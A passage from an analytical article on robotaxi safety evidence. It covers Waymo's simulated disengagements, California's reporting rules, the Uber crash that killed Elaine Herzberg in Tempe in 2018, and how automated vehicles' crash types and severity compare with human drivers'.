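3. If the paths overlap, the recorded path may be unrealistic, because the other person might have reacted to the car. The simulator replaces it with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, including their reaction time.
4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity from what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle.

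Step 3 matters because it helps keep the simulator from producing unrealistic crashes. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian, but the test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep moving. The car behind never had to brake. If the simulator replayed that car's recorded path, the car would hit the back of the slowing robotaxi, even though a real driver would probably have braked.

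Waymo applied this to 6.1 million miles driven with test drivers around Phoenix in 2019. It combined the results with the actual contacts from those miles and from 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020.

| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Light injury possible, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| Light injury possible, airbag deployment in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
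| More serious injury expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

(Two of the simulated contacts were real collisions that would have been somewhat worse if the driver had not taken over.)

The simulations changed the mix of collision types as well as the total. Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions in which someone ran into the Waymo, and only one was an angled collision, the kind that happens when vehicles cross or turn at intersections. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 2 were rear-end and 14 were angled. Test drivers could do little about being hit from behind, but they had been preventing collisions at intersections. The actual contacts alone would therefore have left out most of the evidence about angled collisions, which account for 24% of fatal crashes among human drivers on similar roads, compared with 5% for rear-end collisions.

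The most severe event in the data was also simulated. Another driver turned left across the Waymo's path, and the Waymo braked, slowing by 12 mph before impact. Waymo rated the event's severity near the boundary with the next injury class. All eight airbag-level events involved an error or a traffic violation by another driver, which matters for assigning blame, but someone in the Waymo could still be hurt.

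These results also show how much the definition of a disengagement affects the count. Waymo counted every exit from automated driving here, which is broader than California's definition, and found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of them. Since at least 27 led to simulated contact, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Two years earlier, Waymo had reported one every 5,596 miles in California. Different roads and software may explain some of that gap, but the definition probably explains most of it.

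The method has weaknesses. Waymo built the driving software and the simulator and wrote the paper. Each simulated road user reacted in one fixed way, but a real driver looking at a phone might react later. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, and expect that better models could change some outcomes. The simulations also start from takeovers, so they can't reveal a danger that the test driver didn't notice and that passed without a collision.

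Waymo used more than simulation to decide when its cars were ready to drive without a person. It compared estimated collision rates with human benchmarks and used closed-course tests to check the simulator's assumptions, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

The 2020 figures are out of date. They describe 2019 software in minivans on suburban roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and Waymo now has a far larger record of driving with no test driver to intervene. The method is more useful for companies that still test with drivers, and for any new software that Waymo tests that way.

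### What California requires now

The monthly reports that replaced disengagement reports in 2026 leave companies less room for interpretation in some respects. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must report every takeover in response to a system failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations" of what would have happened without the takeover. It must also choose the cause from a fixed list and describe it in plain language. That should help with a problem Khan and colleagues found in the old data, where only 4% of reports had distinct descriptions.

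When a car brakes hard, the company has to report what kind of object the software was braking for, or that it recognized no object. Regulators can therefore count how often cars brake hard for nothing, which could cause rear-end collisions. The California DMV exempted slower roads because unexpected braking is less likely to cause a collision there. It also set the threshold high enough to exclude ordinary cautious braking, because it thought reporting such braking could mislead the public about safety.

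But the new categories may miss some of the most informative takeovers. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Software that runs as designed but misjudges another driver hasn't clearly malfunctioned. In four of Waymo's simulated collisions, for example, the Waymo turned right across a car that was trying to pass it on the right. A company could argue that a takeover in that situation isn't a system failure, and if the test driver braked, it wouldn't count as hard braking by the software either. The definition does include "degraded" performance, so the DMV could interpret it more broadly. The DMV can also ask for more information about any failure a company reports.

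### The case for counting them internally

Most objections to disengagement rates concern comparisons between companies, or between years in which a company changed how it tested. A company can avoid many of these problems by running its old and new software on the same streets, giving the drivers the same instructions and recording every takeover, however trivial. If the rate of simulated contacts then falls, the software has probably improved on those streets, though the test provides little evidence about collisions too rare to show up in it.

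Recording every takeover also provides more data. California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company can test a light vehicle without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company would have two or three reportable disengagements in that distance at Waymo's 2025 rate, far too few to identify a trend. It would have more than 200 takeovers at the broader rate implied by the Phoenix study.

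Disengagement data are worth keeping mainly because a single takeover can reveal a precursor to a crash. Waymo's engineers simulated each disengagement, used the ones that exposed a weakness to develop software changes, and added the events to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. Even the sparse public reports give some idea of which parts of the system to examine. Khan and colleagues attributed 24% of disengagements with a known cause to prediction, such as misjudging where another road user would go, 21% to planning and 17% to perception. They caution that these categories describe what the system did badly and usually not the root cause.

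A company would do better not to set its test drivers a disengagement target, because a driver worried about the number may brake too late. Before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber tracked how often its drivers intervened.

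## Uber's test record before the 2018 Tempe death

In March 2018, Uber's self-driving cars were struggling to meet the company's Arizona target of 13 miles between interventions, Uber's word for takeovers by the test driver. Wakabayashi reported this in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (2018), a New York Times story based on 100 pages of company documents. On the night of March 18, one of those cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Most of the interventions probably had little to do with what went wrong that night, though knowing about the death makes it easy to see a warning in that figure.

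### What counted as an intervention

A year earlier, Uber's cars had driven much shorter distances between interventions. In one week of March 2017, they averaged about 0.67 miles on one Arizona route and 1.3 miles on another, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Uber also counted "bad experiences", such as a jerk or a hard stop that might startle a passenger. On one Tempe loop, the cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences, according to CityLab (2018).

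These totals included accidental disengagements, disengagements at the end of a route, and takeovers that came earlier than necessary. Uber separately tracked "critical" interventions, which prevented the car from hitting a person or causing more than $5,000 of damage. These interventions happened at least once every 200 miles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber's self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents*.

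It's hard to say how much the cars improved over the following year. In a March 2018 email, a manager wrote that takeovers happened every one to three miles, far more often than the documents in the New York Times story suggest. The documents probably used a narrower definition of a takeover.

### Miller's email

On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager for Uber's self-driving truck project, emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the test driver or the technology. The Information published the email that December.

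The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) summarizes the manager's figures. A car was damaged nearly every other day in February, the fleet hit something every 15,000 miles, and near misses happened as often as every 100 miles.

After a near-crash in November 2017, Miller asked for an investigation, and someone told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* says the investigation took two weeks, although some accounts say Uber ignored the event. MyJoyOnline describes what may be the same event, in which the cars avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. In another case, a car drove along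 a sidewalk in Pittsburgh, and Miller said managers essentially ignored this for days until he raised it.

He asked Uber to put two people in every car, review even minor incidents immediately, stop testing after any crash and let any employee ground the fleet. He also thought Uber could cut the fleet by 85% without slowing development.

Miller left Uber three days after sending the email and later worked for a self-driving truck start-up, so he wasn't a neutral critic by the time the email became public. But 20 current and former employees corroborated his claims to The Information, according to Gizmodo. Uber said that a manager had replied to Miller with a plan to review the claims, and that the crash came shortly afterwards, according to *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018).

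### Two very different collision counts

Miller's two collision figures roughly agree. According to Business Insider, Uber's test mileage grew from one million miles in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash. That is roughly 300,000 miles a month, so one contact every 15,000 miles would mean about 20 contacts a month. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents a month.

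The official count is much lower. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, uses Uber's records. It lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents that happened while the software was driving, from September 2016 to March 2018. At Miller's rate, there would have been about 200 over three million miles.

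The NTSB left out collisions that happened while a person was driving, which may explain part of the gap. Miller may also have been describing only the most recent months, or including scrapes missing from the records Uber handed over.

Another vehicle struck the Uber in 33 of the 37 events, from behind in 25 and from the side in 8. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped car. The Uber hit something in the remaining two. In one, it struck a bent bollard that leaned out of the bicycle lane into its path. In the other, an oncoming vehicle was in the Uber's lane, and the test driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car.

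### The last six seconds

Uber's software labeled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other" before predicting its path. For most objects, it based the prediction on their earlier positions and a likely goal assigned by label. It expected a vehicle, for example, to continue along its lane. When an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It treated anything labeled "other" as stationary.

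The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk because its design didn't consider jaywalking. It could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross, but only if it kept labeling them as pedestrians, and it never labeled Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
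| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
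| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | – | The test driver takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the car's software discarded the record of her movement each time it gave her a new label. The car was traveling at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit her at 39 mph.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If a hazard required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or a very abrupt start to the braking, the software held off braking while it checked whether the hazard was real or the test driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

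Braking immediately at the limit of 7 meters per second squared, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, by a rough calculation. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. The delay in braking therefore probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the system kept changing how it classified her.

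The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

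The test driver, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

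Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave the job to the person behind the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. Business Insider reported that some employees told managers a person working alone might lose concentration over long periods.

### Which causes had shown up before

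Driver distraction was the clearest problem in Uber's test record. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 test drivers breaking its phone policy, even though it checked in-car video infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. Drivers were supposed to be dismissed for using a phone while operating a car, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver before the crash.

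These 18 violations were precursors of the death, but any of them could have happened without a disengagement or a collision. A driver who is watching television also intervenes less often, which would have improved Uber's miles per intervention.

Better software can make human monitoring less reliable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. On the fatal trip, the car had gone about 19 minutes since its last disengagement when it crashed.

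Miller's email described much of this organizational failure. He wrote that Uber hadn't properly vetted or trained several drivers and rarely fired those who repeatedly drove badly. The NTSB found that the unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and let any employee request a halt to testing, both of which Miller had asked for.

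Uber had chosen to delay braking and disable the Volvo system, so it didn't need a minor collision to discover either. Attention to small events may have made the cars more dangerous. A car that often brakes hard for nothing produces many "bad experiences", and suppressing the braking is an easy way to reduce them. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid unnecessary extreme maneuvers. Insiders alleged to Business Insider that senior managers also wanted to give the new chief executive a pleasant demonstration ride. In both explanations, Uber gave up emergency braking to reduce false stops.

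The evidence that anyone had seen the perception fault is much weaker. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) mentions two earlier crashes in which Uber's cars may not have identified objects in the road. These are presumably the crashes into a bollard and a parked car, but a person was steering in the latter. The bollard crash might have revealed a problem with objects at the edge of a lane, but not that the software loses track of a person's movement when their label keeps changing, since a bollard doesn't move.

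Insiders may have known about a broader problem. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on a press account of the program, highlights a statement that the system had trouble tracking obstacles. The published summaries of Miller's email blame the technology in general terms and don't mention lost path histories or jaywalking.

Uber had chances to find the fault. Its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The software may have changed its labels in the same way during some of those encounters, with the driver braking or the pedestrian getting clear in time. But Uber was driving roughly 10,000 miles a day in late 2017, which at one intervention every 13 miles meant about 770 interventions a day. A takeover for a jaywalker would have been one of them. To find the fault, someone would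 have had to replay that takeover and ask why the software hadn't slowed down, as Waymo's engineers did with their simulations.

### Fleets that killed nobody

If Uber's rates were a warning of the Tempe death, they should be worse than those of test fleets that had no deaths. The California figures in this table come from Bigelow and cover the year to November 2017.

| Fleet | Miles per takeover | Miles per collision |
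|---|---|---|
| Uber, to March 2018 | About 13 at best | 15,000 (Miller) or about 86,000 (NTSB count, without the vandalism) |
| Cruise, California | 1,254 | 6,270 |
| Waymo, California | 5,596 | 88,136 |

Collision rates would have pointed to Cruise, not Uber, as the most dangerous of the three large fleets. Even by Miller's figure, Uber's vehicles were in collisions less than half as often as Cruise's. By the NTSB count, Uber's rate was about the same as Waymo's. The counting rules and streets differed, so these rates don't show that Uber was as safe as Waymo.

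Among Waymo, Cruise and Uber, Uber had the highest takeover rate. It was more than 400 times Waymo's, but that comparison is misleading because Waymo's California figure left out routine disengagements. Uber's critical interventions are a closer match. They happened once every 200 miles, 6 times as often as Cruise's reported disengagements and 28 times as often as Waymo's. That difference is still large, and it gives some support to ranking companies by takeover rate. But in 2016 Cruise had reported 18.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 54 miles, according to Fortune (2017), and its test cars killed nobody. Test drivers at Bosch and Mercedes-Benz took over more often than Uber's target allowed, but those fleets drove so little that their lack of deaths is almost no evidence either way.

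Even the comparison with Waymo rests on a single death. By late 2018 Waymo had driven over 10 million miles, according to The Verge, while Uber had driven about three million before the Tempe crash. If the two fleets had been equally dangerous per mile, there would have been a 23% chance that a single death in those 13 million miles involved an Uber. The operators' phone use, the lack of a second operator and the disabled emergency braking are better evidence than the death or the collision rate that Uber was more dangerous.

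Miller thought the companies also differed in how they responded to a single event. He wrote that Waymo, where he had once worked, might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks after something like the sidewalk incident. But Waymo's test drivers also made mistakes. In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company apologized after one of them reacted to avoid one collision and contributed to another, which injured someone.

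Hindsight also affects which warnings become famous. Miller's email drew attention because a death followed within a week, and there may be similar emails at companies where nothing happened. Efrati, a reporter at The Information, described a later email at Uber in which another manager told the chief executive that the cars struggled with simple routes and that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us". The cars still couldn't go more than half a mile without a problem, but they killed nobody else. Uber had resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph.

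## How automated vehicles' crashes differ in type and severity from human drivers' crashes

Another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of the 37 cases on Uber's incident list, a pattern fairly typical of automated test fleets. In California's reports from September 2014 to March 2017, the most common crash was a conventional car running into the back of an automated one, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. In 60% of the cases the impact was light, with a relative speed of less than 10 mph.

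The simplest way to forecast a fleet's severe crashes is to count its minor ones and multiply by the ratio of severe to minor crashes among human drivers. This works only if the fleet crashes in roughly the same ways humans do.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo publishes the largest comparison, which covers its 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 and uses human benchmarks for surface streets. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, an 82.12% reduction. Those figures imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. The breakdown by crash type follows the approach of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

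| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (follows from an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
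| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

(The rows add up to only 989 and 167, probably because the page has no row for head-on injury crashes.)

Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human-driver benchmark. Intersection crashes make up 8% of Waymo's and 39% of the benchmark's. Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear crashes as human drivers would, but they make up a larger share of its injury crashes because the reductions in most other types are much greater.

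The airbag figures suggest that in Waymo's crashes, the other vehicle usually runs into the Waymo. By the same arithmetic, an airbag fired in at least one vehicle in about 80 of Waymo's crashes, but in the Waymo itself in only about 13. The benchmark figures are 437 and 287. Front airbags fire in a car that runs into something, but usually not in one hit from behind.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports part of this account. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. They read the accounts of 736 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. In 78% of the crashes, they judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They then compared the 64 remaining crashes from Waymo's first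 50 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. Human drivers as a group necessarily strike and are struck equally often. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference.

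But Waymo's mix of crash types is much closer to that of human drivers in this study than in Waymo's injury data. Front-to-rear crashes made up 30% of Waymo's total and 31% of the human total. T-bone and angled crashes made up 36% of Waymo's total and 29% of the human total, even though Waymo had 61% fewer of them per mile. The study's categories don't exactly match those in the injury data, since cars can collide at an angle away from an intersection. The study also includes crashes without injuries and covers less than a fifth of the mileage. Still, intersection crashes nearly disappeared in data on injury and airbag crashes, and the same may not hold for milder ones.

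The evidence on which vehicle hits the other is more consistent. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from all companies. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the automated one. In about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was stopped.

In Wiacek's figures, the mix of crash types also depends on whether a test driver is present. Rear-end crashes were about 57% of the total when a test driver was present and the system was on, and about 25% when nobody was at the wheel. That fits Waymo's Phoenix simulations, in which test drivers had prevented many angled collisions but few rear-end ones. But driverless cars also pick up passengers, which test fleets rarely do, and many of their sideswipes happened during pickups.

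### A matched comparison

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared automated-driving and driver-assistance crashes with human-driven crashes in similar circumstances. Their data covered 1,099 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, 1,001 driver-assistance crashes and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They report odds ratios for automated driving, relative to human-driven vehicles, of 0.171 for broadside crashes and 0.457 for rear-end crashes, but 1.988 for crashes while turning and 5.25 for crashes at dawn or dusk.

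Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the last figure as a crash risk about five times that of human drivers. Their study can't establish that, because it compares crashes with other crashes and has no mileage data. The odds ratio of 5.25 means that dawn and dusk crashes are overrepresented among the automated vehicles' crashes after matching, which could happen even if those vehicles crashed less often than humans at every hour of the day. In the unmatched data, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of automated and driver-assistance crashes (3.5%) than of human drivers' crashes (4.9%), so the result depends heavily on the matching.

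The low figure for broadside crashes agrees with Waymo's data, but the low figure for rear-end crashes does not. This may be because the sample is older and includes crashes in which a person was driving the test vehicle. A person was driving in 72% of the crashes where the test vehicle hit someone from behind.

### Injury crashes per serious crash

Light contacts are a poor starting point for comparing crash severity with human drivers. Of Waymo's reported crashes, 41% had a delta-V under 1 mph, but there is no reliable human figure to compare this with. Waymo's share also depends on the reporting rules. An earlier version of Waymo's page put it at 45%. The June 2025 change in federal rules, which Waymo (2025) mentions in its release notes, would lower the share even if driving stayed the same.

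Injuries are the mildest outcome for which Waymo's page makes a direct comparison. Waymo had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, a 94.82% reduction, which works out to 3 against about 58. The ratios of all injury crashes to serious ones are therefore:

- Waymo: 183 / 3 ≈ 61 to 1
- human benchmark: 1,024 / 58 ≈ 18 to 1

By these counts, a Waymo injury crash is less than a third as likely to be serious, but that estimate rests on only three serious crashes. If serious crashes occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% interval for the number expected over this distance is 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing 183 by each end gives a ratio of anywhere from about 295 to 1 to about 21 to 1. The calculation also pools five cities and several years of software.

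The human ratio of 18 to 1 falls just outside that range. If Waymo's injury crashes were as likely to be serious as the benchmark's, about 10 of the 183 would have been serious, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be under 1%. However, the Waymo and benchmark figures count injuries differently, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly strong evidence.

Waymo counts any injury that someone alleges, including those of unknown severity. The human benchmark starts with injuries in police reports. Waymo then adjusts for unreported crashes, which raises the total for all injuries but not for serious ones. Without that adjustment, the human ratio of all injuries to serious ones would be about 12 to 1.

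The adjustment could also be too small. Teoh and colleagues judged that 40 of the 95 injury crashes in their sample (42%) were too slight for a reasonable person to report. If human drivers fail to report injury crashes at that rate, the human ratio rises to about 21 to 1, at the edge of Waymo's interval. Waymo's own ratio could also be too high, because the company lists a possibly serious crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

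Airbag deployments provide a check that doesn't depend on people reporting minor injuries such as a sore neck. Waymo had about 27 airbag crashes for each serious crash (interval roughly 9 to 129), compared with about 7.5 for the benchmark. Waymo's crashes are therefore probably serious less often, though how much less is uncertain.

Some of the difference in severity may be due to empty cars. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared had nobody inside. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. Empty cars do benefit public safety, but that benefit doesn't show how well the software drives.

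### Why the human ratio doesn't carry over

Even a precise human ratio would be wrong for a robotaxi fleet, because it is an average over many crash types with different chances of serious harm. An automated system nearly eliminates some of these types but not others, which changes the average.

In the hypothetical figures below, 1 in 10 intersection injury crashes is serious, compared with 1 in 50 front-to-rear injury crashes. One system prevents 95% of the intersection crashes and half of the front-to-rear ones. The other prevents half of the intersection crashes and 95% of the front-to-rear ones.

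| | Human drivers | System good at intersections | System good at avoiding rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection injury crashes | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| All injury crashes | 200 | 55 | 55 |
| Serious crashes expected | 12 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Injury crashes per serious crash | 17 | 37 | 11 |

The two systems have the same number of injury crashes over the same distance, but the second has more than three times as many serious crashes as the first. A regulator who applied human drivers' ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes would predict 3.3 serious crashes for each system, which is more than double the correct number for the first and about a third too low for the second.

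Waymo's injury data look more like the first system's. That's good for its passengers, but it also means that its ratio, once known, wouldn't apply to a company whose cars have different weaknesses. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues reviewed, 35% of Cruise's were serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's.

The assumption that crash types differ in severity is realistic. Teoh and colleagues judged 83% of head-on crashes and 72% of T-bone crashes to be at least possibly worth reporting to the police, but only 20% of front-to-rear crashes and 7% of backing crashes. The share of crashes judged this way also rose with the automated vehicle's speed, from 14% when it was stopped to 55% when it was going 45 mph or more, although only 11 crashes happened at those speeds.

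*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that different circumstances matter at different levels of severity. Li, Ren and colleagues trained a model on 1,477 federally reported crashes of automated vehicles. Of these, 1,336 injured nobody, 109 caused minor injuries and 32 caused moderate injuries or worse. The model relied mostly on how the vehicles were moving and what the automated vehicle hit to distinguish crashes with no injuries from those with minor ones. It predicted an average 39% chance of minor injury in collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or other exposed road users, compared with 13.5% overall.

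For the worst injuries, the speed limit mattered most. The predicted chance of such an injury was about 1.0% on roads with limits up to 35 mph and 2.7% on roads with limits of 50 mph or more. If this is right, a fleet's operator could learn a lot about what causes minor injuries and still know little about what makes injuries severe.

Li and colleagues conclude that regulators should move from counting events to watching scenarios, such as repeated conflicts with people moving through ordinary traffic. They also want dedicated reviews of crashes on faster roads, even if there are few of them. The advice is sensible, but their model supports it only weakly. When classifying test crashes, the model correctly identified none of those with moderate or worse injuries. It had only 32 such crashes to learn from, so the link between severity and speed limits is believable mainly because it follows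 from physics. The arithmetic in the table above is a stronger argument for watching scenarios, and it doesn't depend on the model.

### Severe crashes that other drivers cause

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco struck a stopped Waymo in a crash that killed a person. Waymo's injury figures and the human benchmark both include crashes like this one, regardless of fault. But minor mistakes by Waymo's software probably could not have predicted it, because a fleet that often scrapes parked cars would be no more exposed to a speeding driver while stopped in traffic than a fleet that never does.

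Crashes in which the automated vehicle isn't the main contributor may well be the majority of the severe ones. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to two of the six crashes in their sample that caused a serious injury, and to 23 (14%) of the 159 that might have merited a police report. Six crashes are too few to establish a proportion, but they suggest that a company tracking only its own errors would be looking for precursors to a minority of the severe crashes its cars will be in.

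How people drive in the same city probably predicts the rest better than the fleet's record of small mistakes does. If a city has many speeding drivers, stopped cars there will get hit hard more often, whether a person or a computer is driving them.

The robotaxi's behavior can still contribute to a crash that is legally someone else's fault. Braking abruptly for no reason makes both minor and serious rear-end collisions more likely, so a rise in minor ones could warn of serious ones. In Wiacek's data, though, only 9% of the driverless vehicles rear-ended by another driver were slowing down at the time, while 78% were stopped. Some of the stopped vehicles may have braked sharply a moment earlier, so 9% is a lower limit on how often braking played a part.

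A robotaxi can also respond well to other road users' mistakes. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 322 Californian crashes and identified intersections as prone to severe ones, with habitual violations and expectations about behavior among the main causes. A good driver can sometimes avoid a collision with someone who runs a red light. How often a robotaxi does the same depends on its software, which engineers can test without waiting for a fatal crash.

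Waymo has tested how its software responds to severe threats by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers and simulating the software in place of one of the drivers. In an earlier set of crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a harder standard, comparing the software with a model of a sober human whose eyes are on the danger. The software reduced the risk of serious injury relative to that model in every simulated event. This work shares the weaknesses of Waymo's simulated takeovers, but it measures the response to severe threats directly, which a count of minor collisions can't do.

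Minor crashes can reveal the same weakness if someone looks for it. For example, a driver might run a red light and clip the rear corner of a robotaxi, causing a few hundred dollars of damage. The robotaxi had a green light, so a company that sorts crashes by fault might set this one aside. But a replay might show that the software detected the other car in time and braked a second late. With slightly different timing, the same delay would let the other car hit the passenger door. Federal rules no longer require reports of crashes as minor as the first one, so the company may be the only one able to notice the delay.

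## Whether minor and serious crash rates move together in Waymo's data

Replaying a minor crash can reveal a cause that might later hurt someone, but it doesn't show whether a fleet's serious crashes become rarer when its minor ones do. To test that, researchers need both rates for the same fleet over several periods. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes its mileage, so researchers can attempt the test only with Waymo's data. Those data show a large and steady advantage over human drivers, but they include only three serious crashes, too few to show whether the two rates are linked.

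### The published reductions

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) published the first peer-reviewed results, covering 7.1 million rider-only miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. Later figures come from successive versions of Waymo's safety page. All percentages below compare Waymo with the human benchmark.

| Source | Data through | Miles (millions) | Any injury | Airbag fired in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
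|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | October 2023 | 7.1 | −85% | – | – |
| Waymo | September 2025 | 127.2 | −81.4% | −81.6% | −89.8% |
| Waymo | December 2025 | 170.7 | −81.7% | −82.7% | −92.1% |
| Waymo | March 2026 | 220.6 | −81.9% | −82.2% | −94.1% |
| Waymo | June 2026 | 271.3 | −82.1% | −81.7% | −94.8% |

Waymo's peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, which falls between the first two rows, put the reduction in serious crashes at 85%.

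The first row isn't directly comparable with the others. According to Waymo (2025), in October 2024 the company began weighting the human benchmark by where its cars drive, which raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%. It also began counting injuries of unknown severity. Waymo's injury crash rate rose by 80%, from 0.41 per million miles in the first study to 0.74 in the data through September 2025, while its advantage over human drivers hardly changed. But the 0.41 is based on only about three crashes, so much of the rise could be chance.

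The table has no column for property damage because researchers disagree about how often human drivers have minor collisions. Kusano and colleagues had two benchmarks for San Francisco. Police records, corrected for unreported crashes, gave 10.5 crashes per million miles, while data from a fleet with recording equipment, mostly used for ride-hailing, gave 64.9. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in three of the six comparisons that included property damage, and the other three were inconclusive. Leaving out collisions with a delta-V below 1 mph removed about half of Waymo's crashes, and its crash rate was then clearly lower than the human rate in all but one comparison.

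The same study found that Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes, many of which caused only property damage, was 55% below the benchmark, compared with 85% for injuries.

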